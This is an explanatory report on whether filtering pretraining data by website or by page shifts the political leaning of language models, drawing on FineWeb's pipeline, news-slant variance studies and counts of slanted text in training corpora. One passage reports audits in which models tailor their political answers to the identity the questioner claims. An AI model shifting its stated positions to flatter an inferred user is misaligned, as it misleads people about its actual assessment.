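# Domain-level and document-level filtering of pretraining data and the political leaning of language models

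## How a web page becomes training text, and what each filter judges

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, most of which comes from the web. Developers filter this text because much of the web is unfit for training, including spam, error pages, shop listings and press releases repeated on hundreds of sites. Domain-level filtering keeps, drops or reweights all the pages of a website based on one judgement about the site, where a "domain" is a registered web address such as cnn.com. Document-level filtering judges each page by its own text, where a "document" is the text extracted from one page.

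The choice between domain-level and document-level filtering may matter politically because websites differ in their political leaning. A domain-level filter that excludes a newspaper removes both its opinion columns and its football reports, while a document-level filter might keep one and remove the other, even if nobody intended it to. Whether this affects the political leaning of the finished model is an open question. Nobody appears to have trained two otherwise identical models, one on domain-filtered and one on document-filtered text, and compared their politics. The existing evidence covers parts of the process, and interpreting it requires knowing how a page is processed before it enters a corpus and what researchers mean when they call a page, a newspaper or a model left-leaning.

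### One news page, step by step

An article on a regional newspaper's website, say about a city council's vote on rent control, can become training text only if a crawler first collects it. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes a new archive every month or two. The April 2024 archive held 2.7 billion pages, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

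Common Crawl cannot fetch every page, so it chooses largely by site. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that the crawler ranks hosts by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when many other hosts can reach a host through few links. (A host is a full server name such as edition.cnn.com, so one domain can have several.) The crawl therefore favors well-linked hosts before any developer filters the data. These hosts do not necessarily have better pages. Across 5.7 million hosts, the correlation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and how many of its pages passed a quality filter was −0.08, which is close to zero.

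The next steps depend on the developer. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl archives, is a good example because Hugging Face published the code, the test models and the reasons for each step. The recipe in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) starts with a blocklist of web addresses meant to remove adult content. No other step filters pages by the site they come from. The list has nothing to do with politics, and the newspaper passes this step.

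Text extraction then turns the page's HTML into plain text and is meant to remove boilerplate such as menus, footers, sign-up prompts and lists of related headlines. Extractors differ in how much boilerplate they leave behind. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in them and ran the extractor trafilatura on the raw pages instead. A small language classifier then keeps the page if it gives English a score of at least 0.65.

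The rent-control article next goes through a set of hand-written rules. Some come from MassiveText, an earlier corpus by Google DeepMind, and check word count, repetition and whether ordinary function words are present. Others come from C4, a 2019 corpus, and drop pages with placeholder text or a curly bracket, which is a sign of computer code. Penedo and colleagues added three rules of their own, which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. None of these rules considers which site a page comes from, but they will still keep some of a site's pages and remove others. An article in full sentences passes easily, while the newspaper's politics front page, a column of headlines without full stops, probably does not.

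Deduplication removes near-copies. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words, computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them and sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If the pages have similarity $s$, this happens with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14},$$

which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. From each cluster of duplicates one page survives, picked at random.

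Deduplication matters for news because dozens of papers can print the same agency report almost word for word, and chance decides whose copy stays. FineWeb deduplicates each archive separately, because removing duplicates across all 96 at once threw out up to 90% of the oldest archives, and the text that remained was worse than the text removed. As a result, an article that stays online can enter the corpus many times if the crawler keeps revisiting it. When the team tried keeping a single copy per web address, 71.5% of the tokens disappeared. FineWeb therefore gives some sites more weight than others because of how the crawler revisits pages, without anyone having judged the sites.

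Sources differ on the order of the steps. The paper places deduplication before the C4 rules and the custom rules, while the accompanying *FineWeb Datasheet* lists it after all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a much newer pipeline, also places deduplication before filtering. The order can determine whether a story stays in the dataset. If deduplication comes first, the one remaining copy of a news agency report may be on a cluttered page that the line rules then reject, even though a cleaner copy existed elsewhere.

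FineWeb applies no further filters, but its offshoot FineWeb-Edu adds a quality classifier, a model that scores documents by their resemblance to text somebody considers good. The team had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, trained a small model to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. That removed 92% of FineWeb. To pass, the rent-control article would have to read like something a teacher could use, and plenty of competent journalism does not. The shift in topics is consistent with this. Material that the team labelled "History, Culture, Politics" gained 2.2 percentage points of the corpus, while "Politics, Conflict, International" lost 0.7 and "Crime, Law, Police" lost 1.2.

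A more common design starts from a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of well-rated answers from Reddit. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, set out how it works. One trains a classifier to tell trusted documents from ordinary web documents, scores every web page $x$ with it, and keeps the top fraction $k$. If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score is

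$$s(x)=\frac{a(x)}{a(x)+b(x)},$$

where $a(x)$ measures how likely such a page is in the trusted collection and $b(x)$ how likely it is on the web at large. A page does well by resembling the trusted set and also by being unlike the rest of the web. Plain news prose is everywhere on the web, so it should score lower than a rarer genre that resembles the trusted set equally well. Nait Saada and colleagues doubt that "quality" is the right word for this. Their models got better at exam questions as the filter grew stricter, but often got worse at predicting the trusted text itself, and they suspect that the score has more to do with style and subject than with merit.

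The FineWeb team chose its processing steps by training small models on each version of the data and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. None of the benchmarks measured political leaning, and the team's bias check looked at words for gender, religion and age. Any effect of FineWeb's filters on the balance of left and right is therefore a by-product.

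### The two filters, defined

Each document $x$ comes from a site $h(x)$ and has text $t(x)$. A filter gives the document a weight $w(x)$. A weight of 0 drops it, 1 keeps it, and other values make it rarer or more frequent in training. A domain rule has the form $w(x)=g(h(x))$, so two pages of the same site always get the same weight, whatever their text. A document rule has the form $w(x)=g(t(x))$, so it may keep one page of a site and drop another. FineWeb's adult blocklist is a domain rule, while the language check, the hand-written rules and the educational classifier are document rules. Deduplication fits neither form, because whether a page is kept depends on what other pages contain.

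The political difference between the two follows from a little arithmetic. Suppose every document has a slant between −1 (left) and +1 (right), and site $h$ has $n_h$ documents with average slant $\ell_h$. Under a domain rule with site weights $w_h$, the average slant of the corpus is

$$L=\frac{\sum_h w_h\,n_h\,\ell_h}{\sum_h w_h\,n_h}.$$

A domain rule can change how much each site counts but not the site's average leaning $\ell_h$, while a document rule can change both. For example, a newspaper with 600 left-leaning pages and 400 right-leaning ones has an average of −0.2. Any domain rule either keeps that 60:40 mixture or removes the paper. A quality classifier that passes half of the left-leaning pages and a quarter of the right-leaning ones leaves 300 and 100, which moves the paper's average to −0.5. This could happen without any political intent, for instance if the paper's right-leaning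 pages were mostly short opinion pieces and the classifier scored long reports higher. If all pages of a site had the same slant, the difference between the two kinds of rule would matter much less politically.

The boundary between domain and document rules is a bit blurry in practice. A document rule can behave like a domain rule if it responds to a newspaper's name in a leftover footer. Developers also combine the two on purpose. The simplest way is to filter sites with a list and then score the remaining pages, which is effectively what FineWeb-Edu does. Another is to give sites graded weights instead of either keeping or dropping them. Each FineWeb record also stores the page's web address with its text, so anyone who downloads the corpus can still apply a domain rule.

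Recent pipelines put most of their effort into the document side. *CuraWeb* (2026) first applies rules and then scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety; one low score is enough to remove a page, and this second stage cut the corpus from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. The developers of the Laguna models rank pages more than they exclude them. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a composite score removes 25.8% of web samples outright and sorts the remainder into buckets for sampling. (A warning for anyone who goes on to read this literature: the *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes "domain-specific" filtering, but its domains are subject areas such as mathematics and code.)

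A domain rule is cheaper to run than a document rule. A program can compare a page's address with a list before extracting any text, and Hugging Face counts extraction among the most expensive steps of its pipeline. A document rule needs the extracted text and a score for every page. For FineWeb-Edu, scoring took 6,000 hours on H100 processors. That is a substantial expense but not a prohibitive one, since the same team spent an estimated 80,000 hours training its small test models. The limit on human labour is harder to get around. A few people can rate a thousand news sites and debate the ratings in public, but nobody can read a billion pages, so a document rule always means relying on a model's scores.

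Ostendorff tried a compromise for the crawling stage, which was to score three pages from each host and then fetch more from the hosts whose samples scored well. In simulations with a small budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. It works because pages on the same host tend to be similar. Across ten classifiers, between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores was between hosts. The rest was between pages of the same host, which a site-level rule can't separate. These scores mostly measure usefulness for training, though, and a site whose pages are all equally useful could still be politically mixed.

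### How researchers measure leaning

There are two usual ways to measure an outlet's political leaning. Rating organisations such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check have reviewers place it on a scale from left to right. Audience measures infer its position from the politics of the people who read it or share its links. They are cheaper and cover more sites, but they can give a local television station a conservative score because its viewers are conservative, regardless of what it broadcasts. Both methods produce the single score per outlet that a domain rule needs, but neither measures how much the outlet's pages differ from one another.

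To measure the political leaning of documents, researchers have people label them, or have a model do so and check its labels against people's. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of a careful check, although it used texts written by language models, not web pages. Two team members labelled 500 texts as for, against or neutral on a given issue, with grades in between, and disagreed on 14. The best of 13 candidate models reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 on the full scale and 0.88 when "mostly" and "only" were treated as the same grade. It almost never labelled a "for" text as "against", or the reverse. News articles are probably harder to label, because each of these texts had a single named issue and an article can lean through what it leaves out.

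Political leaning is hardest to measure in models. Researchers usually present a model with policy statements and record whether it agrees. The best-known questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers, none of them neutral. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic position from left to right and a social position from libertarian to authoritarian. The test's makers do not publish the weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers, and found that only 18 statements affect the economic score and that one affects neither score.

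An alternative is to compare a model's answers with those of voters. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 57–63% of the questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

Researchers have disputed how far to trust such scores since *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) criticized the use of the Political Compass test. The paper covers twelve earlier studies, ten of which forced models to choose one of the test's four answers. When the researchers didn't force a choice, each of the ten models they tested failed to pick an option at least about a quarter of the time, and four never gave a valid answer. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives"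 a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", also moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. When the researchers asked for a short opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, the two models tested this way switched from agreeing to disagreeing on about a third of the statements.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test by arguing that the direction of a model's bias agrees across questionnaires, even if its exact position does not. Röttger and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every rewording. But the direction can change too. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats on the 500 most partisan survey questions fell from 70–77%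 to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the models much less. Their explanation is that models assume a bare questionnaire comes from an academic who expects left-leaning answers, and that part of the measured leaning comes from accommodating this imagined person.

Researchers now give the test in many variations and average the results. Debevc and colleagues gave each model the Political Compass in 300 set-ups across 14 languages, and reversed the answer options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first one. Most models still came out left-libertarian on average, with language alone shifting scores by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. The smallest model, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored near the centre because its answers hardly depended on the statements. Its individual answers pointed left no more often than chance. This is a problem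 for testing filters, because experiments on pretraining data tend to use small models. FineWeb's test models had 1.71 billion parameters. Two such models, one for each kind of filter, might both score near zero and wrongly suggest that the filter makes no difference.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a general move from questionnaires towards free text. The largest example is *IssueBench*, which combines 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help with 212 issues in three framings to make 2.49 million prompts. The eight models that Röttger and colleagues tested took a consistent stance, sometimes a neutral one, on at least 70% of the issues. On 20 issues with American polling data, they were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. These prompts resemble real use of these systems much more than questionnaires do, but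 they require a model that can follow a request, and a model fresh from pretraining mostly continues text.

Chatbots are trained further after pretraining, on example conversations and human ratings of answers, and this stage sets the positions they take by default. Debevc and colleagues report that the dominant explanation for the leftward lean is the raters' preferences, though they do not test it. The material used at this stage may also be more skewed than the web text used in pretraining. A chatbot's score is therefore weak evidence of how its developers filtered the web. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to compare two models trained on differently filtered text, either before this later training or after putting both through exactly the same version of it.

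## How much political slant varies within a website

A domain-level filter applies a site's rating to all its pages, so it misclassifies more pages on sites whose articles vary more in slant. Economists and political scientists have measured this variation in American news, mostly to learn what people read on social media. Their results also apply to the choice between filtering by site and filtering by page.

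### Rating a million news articles

The largest measurement comes from Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*. They collected nearly everything that about 100 of the most visited American news outlets published online in 2019, some 3.27 million articles. A classifier removed sport, entertainment, weather and other soft news, leaving 1,054,124 articles on politics and public affairs, including opinion pieces.

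Two freelance raters with graduate degrees read 3,759 of these articles and scored each from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). They considered an article's language ("death tax" counts as right-leaning, "estate tax" as left-leaning), the position it takes and what it covers. For example, an article leans right in its coverage if it reports how many jobs a minimum-wage bill might eliminate but leaves out how many people the bill might lift out of poverty. The raters saw the title and text but not the outlet's name. This matters because a rater who knows that an article comes from Fox News may score it further right than the text deserves. In the 6% of cases where the two disagreed about the direction of the slant, a research assistant also rated the article, and that score replaced one of theirs.

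To score the other articles, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google DeepMind, on 3,033 of the rated ones. They first removed boilerplate with standard text extractors and then with a second language model, and replaced each outlet's name with a placeholder. On articles held back for testing, Gemma's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the two raters' scores. No model could have got much above 0.91, because the raters' scores contain errors. Both raters described themselves as weakly liberal, which could have skewed the scale, but Gemma's scores also correlated at 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, a watchdog whose panels each have one member from the left, centre and right.

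Most of the articles had little or no political slant. Gemma scored 37% of them at exactly 0, and three quarters of the rest leaned left. Only 11% scored 2 or more in either direction.

### Splitting the variance

To find out how much of the slant belongs to outlets, Braghieri and colleagues wrote each rating as a sum of four parts:

$$R_{ijk}=u+O_i+A_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $R_{ijk}$ is rater $k$'s score for article $j$ from outlet $i$, and $u$ is the average over all articles. $O_i$ is the difference between the outlet's average and $u$, $A_{ij}$ is the difference between the article's slant and its outlet's average, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the rater's error. The variance of true slant is then $\mathrm{Var}(O)+\mathrm{Var}(A)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(O)$ is the variance between outlets and $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is the variance within them.

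Rating errors are unrelated to the outlet, so uncorrected they would look like variation within it and distort this split. The team estimated the error variance from the raters' disagreements and subtracted it, using the fact that the average squared difference between two ratings of the same article is twice the error variance. They used only human ratings for this step, so Gemma's mistakes do not affect it, and had the raters score 800 more articles so that small outlets would have about 30 each.

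Differences between outlets accounted for 30% of the variance in slant. The other 70% lay within outlets. The correlation between an article's slant and its outlet's average follows directly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(O)}{\mathrm{Var}(O)+\mathrm{Var}(A)}}=\sqrt{0.30}\approx 0.55.$$

An outlet's average slant is a fairly weak guide to the slant of a single page. Guessing each article's slant from its outlet would give a typical error only 16% smaller than guessing the overall average every time. If slant followed a bell curve, an article and its outlet would fall on the same side of the overall average about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The averages of the New York Times and Fox News were 0.88 points apart, yet at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the opposite way from its average.

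The exact split depends on how much of the raters' disagreement counts as error. Their original scores correlated at 0.56, which rose to 0.72 after the research assistant's changes. If the outlets' 30% share is based on the amended scores, using the original ones would raise it to roughly 39%, and most of the variation would still be within outlets.

Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) got a similar answer with a different measure in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*. They trained a model to predict a politician's party from the text of articles the politician had tweeted, then applied it to more than nine million articles published by almost 300 American newspapers between 2013 and 2018. Outlets explained 20% of the variation in slant and individual journalists 8%. Another 7% came from sorting, meaning that left-leaning journalists tend to work at left-leaning papers. Sorting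 also increases the differences between papers' averages, so the figure to compare with 30% is about 27% or slightly more. That figure is probably a bit low, because the total variation includes the slant model's errors.

One published figure suggests less variation. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) defends the common practice of giving every article its outlet's label on the grounds that individually labelled articles differ from their outlet's label in only 3.11% of cases. That figure comes from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020). It is low partly because sorting articles into left, centre and right hides variation within each class. But that can't fully explain it if half of the articles at the New York Times and Fox News are neutral or lean the other way. A more likely explanation is that the labels for articles and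 outlets both came from AllSides, whose reviewers may have let an outlet's reputation influence how they judged its articles. Ratings by people who never saw the outlet's name are better evidence of the text's slant.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* also shows that borrowed labels can be wrong. The researchers had treated all the Common Crawl news articles in one of its datasets as political. Their best classifier labeled many of these articles non-political, and when the researchers read a selection of those, most were non-political.

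It is unclear how well the 70% figure applies to the rest of the web. A real crawl of a news site also contains recipes and match reports, which probably have little slant and would make a partisan site look more mixed. A blog with one author and one cause probably varies less than a newspaper. Braghieri and colleagues also left out ten outlets whose text they could not retrieve properly. These included Daily Kos on the left and the Daily Wire on the right, and such strongly partisan sites would have raised the share of variation between outlets. No one trained a language model on these articles, so the split describes possible training text but doesn't show how that text would affect a model.

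### Which sites are mixed

The 70% figure is an average over very different outlets. The table gives examples from Braghieri and colleagues. The averages are weighted by Facebook clicks, and the spread is the standard deviation of Gemma's scores, which includes some scoring error.

| Outlet | Average slant | Spread within the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Vox | −1.46 | 0.61 |
| MSNBC | −1.40 | 0.61 |
| New York Times | −0.90 | 0.74 |
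| Mediaite | −0.46 | 1.14 |
| Click2Houston | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| Detroit News | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Fox News | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Breitbart | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| National Review | 1.30 | 1.34 |

Most of the right-leaning outlets in the data vary more in slant than the left-leaning ones. A single rating therefore describes MSNBC's political coverage quite well but Fox News's badly. If a developer removes both sites for balance, the removed text will not be balanced, because nearly all the MSNBC pages lean left, while the Fox News pages include many neutral reports and some that lean left.

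Opinion pieces make up 22% of the articles, and 43% of them score 2 or more in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. About six in seven strongly slanted articles are therefore opinion pieces. A document rule that recognized opinion writing could remove most of the strong slant and keep the reporting, which no domain rule can do. For at least some papers, filtering by web address is an option between the two that takes little computation. The New York Times puts the word "opinion" in the web addresses of its columns, so a program could sort them out without processing their text.

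Slant also varies by subject. Local and international news is much less slanted than national news, with about 3% of articles scoring 2 or more, compared with 17% of national ones. Left-leaning articles are more often about the environment, policing and gender, and right-leaning ones about the economy and social policy. A document filter that keeps more articles on some topics than others can therefore shift a site's political balance, even if it wasn't designed to select by politics.

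Sites with an average slant near the centre are the hardest to interpret. A list of centrist sites would include both Click2Houston and The Detroit News. Click2Houston, the website of a local television station, averages near the centre because most of its articles are mild. The Detroit News averages even closer to the centre, partly because it publishes articles that lean in opposite directions and offset each other.

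Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, found the same problem in audience scores. They matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and examined the political stories their owners shared in 2017 and 2018. Each story and each domain got a score between −1 (shared only by Democrats) and 1 (shared only by Republicans). The Wall Street Journal's score was often a poor description of its individual stories. It scored −0.34, which is moderate given the Twitter average of −0.39, but its ten stories with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, and the ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans.

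To count such cases, Green and colleagues worked out how far a story's score could differ from its domain's by chance, given how many people had shared it, and allowed a further margin of 0.1. At the New York Times, which scored −0.59, only 5% of stories fell outside this range. One was an editorial denouncing the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, which scored 0.25. The proportion was much higher at domains near zero, such as Mediaite and the New York Post. This is partly because a site can only get an extreme average if nearly all its stories have extreme audiences, while a moderate average can come from moderate stories or from a mixture of left and right. Facebook data on shares, clicks and views showed the same pattern. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) offers similar evidence from Twitter in Germany, where most articles circulated on one side or the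 other, and stories from the magazine Focus rarely reached both.

Audiences can differ between stories for reasons other than content, so the team also had people judge whether 1,000 stories would appeal more to Democrats or to Republicans. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the stories' own audience scores and at 0.55 with their domains' scores (the match with the correlation derived above is a coincidence). The difference between the two correlations would be smaller in a random sample of stories, because the team deliberately picked more stories whose scores were far from their domain's.

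Audience scores for single stories can also reflect the site that published them. Braghieri and colleagues found an Associated Press report on child marriage and immigration that had appeared word for word on four news sites. Gemma scored the text at 0, but the audience score was −0.53 for the copy at Business Insider and 0.55 for the copy at the New York Post, because the two sites have different readers. A document filter that labels pages by who shared them would therefore still be filtering partly by site. The example is mildly reassuring for domain filtering, because a developer who drops the New York Post still keeps this report if one of the other copies stays in the data.

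### Dropping a site or filtering its pages

A document-level filter can change a site's leaning only if the site's pages vary in slant and the filter selects for something correlated with slant. Readers offer a test, since they also pick only some of a site's pages. Braghieri and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans. Within each outlet, Democrats and Republicans who started from the homepage read articles of nearly the same slant, with a gap of 0.01 points. When they came from social media, the gap was about 0.12 points, although that estimate is imprecise.

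In the much larger Facebook data, selection changed the outlets' averages considerably. The New York Times and Fox News looked much more partisan when articles were weighted by Facebook clicks, with a gap of 1.40 points, compared with 0.88 when each published article counted once. A quality classifier might behave like the homepage readers or like the Facebook users, and the variance split is not enough to tell which.

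A hypothetical example shows how removing a whole site for its political slant can unbalance a corpus. Site A has 40 left-leaning articles, 50 neutral ones and 10 right-leaning ones. Site B has 10 left-leaning, 50 neutral and 40 right-leaning. Together they have 50 articles on each side. If a developer drops site B because it leans right on average, the ratio of left to right goes from 1:1 to 4:1. The corpus also loses 50 neutral articles and 10 left-leaning ones that the developer wasn't trying to remove.

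The developer could instead keep both sites and remove every slanted page. A perfect classifier would leave 100 neutral articles, but real classifiers miss some slanted pages and may miss more on one side than the other. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) built a classifier from two open language models to count left- and right-leaning documents in training corpora. They tested it on 2,923 of the articles labelled by Braghieri's raters. Its recall was 0.59 for left-leaning articles, 0.86 for neutral ones and 0.75 for right-leaning ones. If the classifier labels every slanted article it misses as neutral, $50\times(1-0.59)=20.5$ left-leaning articles and $50\times(1-0.75)=12.5$ right-leaning ones stay in the corpus.

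| What the developer does | Left | Neutral | Right | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| Drops site B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Removes slanted pages, with the recall above | 20.5 | 86 | 12.5 | 1.6 to 1 |

Classifier error alone thus tilts a balanced set of articles to the left. The filter multiplies any starting left-to-right ratio by $0.41/0.25=1.64$, so a corpus that started at 3:1 would end up near 5:1, though with far fewer slanted articles in total. If each left-leaning article counts as −1 and each right-leaning one as 1, the average slant in the example is −0.07 after document filtering and −0.30 after dropping site B. The flawed document filter skews this corpus much less than dropping site B does, but keeping both sites unfiltered gives the best balance because their slants cancel out.

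The assumption about missed pages is a simplification. Ceron and colleagues' precision figures imply that about 85% of the missed articles were labelled "neutral" and the rest were labelled as leaning to the opposite side. A filter that removes everything with a slanted label would also remove these mislabelled articles. Even if all of them were left-leaning, the assumption least favourable to the argument, the filter would still leave about 1.3 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one.

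The classifier could make such errors without being politically biased. About 47% of the articles in the full 2019 data lean left and 16% lean right, but the number of strongly slanted articles is about the same on each side. Roughly one in nine left-leaning articles is therefore strongly slanted, compared with more than one in three right-leaning ones. This makes the typical left-leaning article milder and easier to mistake for a neutral one. If this is the main reason for the difference in recall, the left-leaning pages the classifier misses are mostly mild, and counting them overstates the tilt they cause.

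The imbalance also appears outside news. Ceron and colleagues tried the classifier on documents from Dolma, a corpus for training open models, and it found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Filtering with that recall would remove most slanted pages, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages would grow by a factor of 1.7. The test set had only 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents, so the factor of 1.7 could easily be off. A developer whose classifier gives graded scores could correct the imbalance by measuring recall on a labelled sample and then setting a stricter cut-off for one side, a correction that a domain rule doesn't allow.

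### Using the site to correct a noisy page score

Since outlets explain 30% of the variance, their identity does carry information, and it would be wasteful to ignore it when the scores for pages are unreliable. Suppose a page gets a score $y$ and its site has an average of $m$. Under the model of ratings above, the best linear estimate of the page's true slant lies between the two:

$$\hat{s}=m+\lambda\,(y-m),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

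The weight $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in a site's page scores that reflects real differences between its pages. If scores had no error, $\lambda$ would be 1 and the site's average would not affect the estimate for a page. As the error grows, $\lambda$ falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the site's average.

With the total variance of true slant set to 1, the variance within sites is 0.70. Two raters whose scores correlate at 0.72 each have an error variance of $(1-0.72)/0.72=0.39$, so $\lambda=0.70/(0.70+0.39)=0.64$. If an article scores 1 at an outlet whose average is −0.5, its estimated true slant is $-0.5+0.64\times1.5=0.46$, which is still right-leaning but only about half its score.

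The result changes if the scores are less reliable. Braghieri and colleagues cite earlier work by Peterson, Goel and Iyengar, in which crowd workers' ratings correlated at only 0.23. At that correlation, the error variance is 3.35 and $\lambda$ drops to 0.17. The estimate for the same article becomes −0.24, so it now counts as left-leaning because of where it appeared.

The same model gives the share of the variance in true slant that remains unexplained under each approach:

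| Quality of the page scores | Page score alone | Site average alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters (correlation 0.72) | 28% | 70% | 25% |
| Crowd workers (correlation 0.23) | 77% | 70% | 58% |

Page scores are more accurate than site averages if two independent ratings of the same page correlate above 0.30, which equals the outlets' share of the variance in slant, and less accurate if the correlation is lower. Good page scores are much better than site averages and gain little from being combined with them. The fine-tuned Gemma is well above the threshold and on its own leaves about 30% of the variance in slant unexplained, much like a trained rater. Before fine-tuning, its rank correlation with the raters' average was only 0.50. After allowing for the raters' errors, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 with true slant, no better than the outlet's average,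 though the conversion is rough because it starts from a rank correlation. A developer who asks an off-the-shelf model for the slant of each page may therefore learn no more than from a list of outlets, at a far higher price.

There is some direct evidence that knowing the site helps predict an article's leaning. Classifiers easily learn to recognize an article's source from its text, so Baly and colleagues trained theirs not to. It predicted the leaning of single articles better when they gave it background information about the source. Boxell and colleagues found that journalists who changed newspapers moved 77% of the way from the old paper's average slant to the new one's, so an outlet's average slant helps predict a page's slant even when we know who wrote it.

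The formula can misjudge untypical pages. In January 2019 the conservative columnist Bret Stephens wrote a New York Times column about Venezuela and socialism that Braghieri and colleagues regard as clearly conservative. A combined score would move it to the left because most of the paper leans that way. This reduces the average error over all pages, but the remaining errors mainly affect writers who disagree with the rest of their outlet. The formula also needs an average for each site. If these are averages of page scores, random errors cancel out over thousands of pages, but a classifier that keeps mistaking mild left-leaning articles for neutral ones will also get the averages wrong. A single value of $\lambda$ suits few outlets exactly. Articles at Fox News vary much more than those at the New York Times, so an unusual score there is more likely to be real and should keep more of its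 weight.

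## Counts of left- and right-leaning material in training corpora

A filter's effect on the politics of a corpus depends on how much slanted text the corpus contains and which sites supply it. Ceron and colleagues counted this text in the training data of three open models: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They chose models whose training datasets do not overlap, so that a lean common to all three could not come from a shared dataset.

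### Counting by document

The team drew a uniform random sample from each corpus, aiming for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, OLMo's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out the code and mathematics parts and then removed non-English documents.

Two open language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document left, neutral or right. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as slanted. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was used. This rule catches more slanted documents but also wrongly flags more neutral ones, which the team accepted because a later step checked the documents again. "Neutral" covers both even-handed political writing and text with no politics in it. Most of the neutral documents were nonpolitical, such as medical studies, small talk and advertisements for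 online services.

| Corpus | Use | Left | Right | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
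| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, but only about one in twenty pretraining documents is slanted. The imbalance is much greater in the post-training data in the last two rows. An earlier version of the paper found that common political topics in OLMo 2's post-training data included inclusive education, gender equality and restrictions on hate speech. Developers include such material to make a chatbot polite and harmless. Little of it is crawled web text, so the choice between domain-level and document-level filtering hardly affects it.

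The samples are large enough that sampling error is small. The 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3's ratio of left- to right-leaning documents runs from 1.73 to 1.82. That interval ignores classifier errors, which could affect the ratio much more. The classifier misses more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and correcting for this alone would raise the ratio to between 1.9 and 2.3, depending on which of the team's two test sets one uses.

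False positives, meaning neutral documents labeled as left- or right-leaning, are harder to correct for. Of the news articles the team used for testing, 39% were neutral, compared with about 94% of the documents in Dolma 3. If the classifier mislabeled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents in this way, these errors would make up about a sixth of all the documents it counted as slanted. The test articles were also American, while the corpora contain plenty of text about Indian and Israeli politics, where an American left-right scale may not fit.

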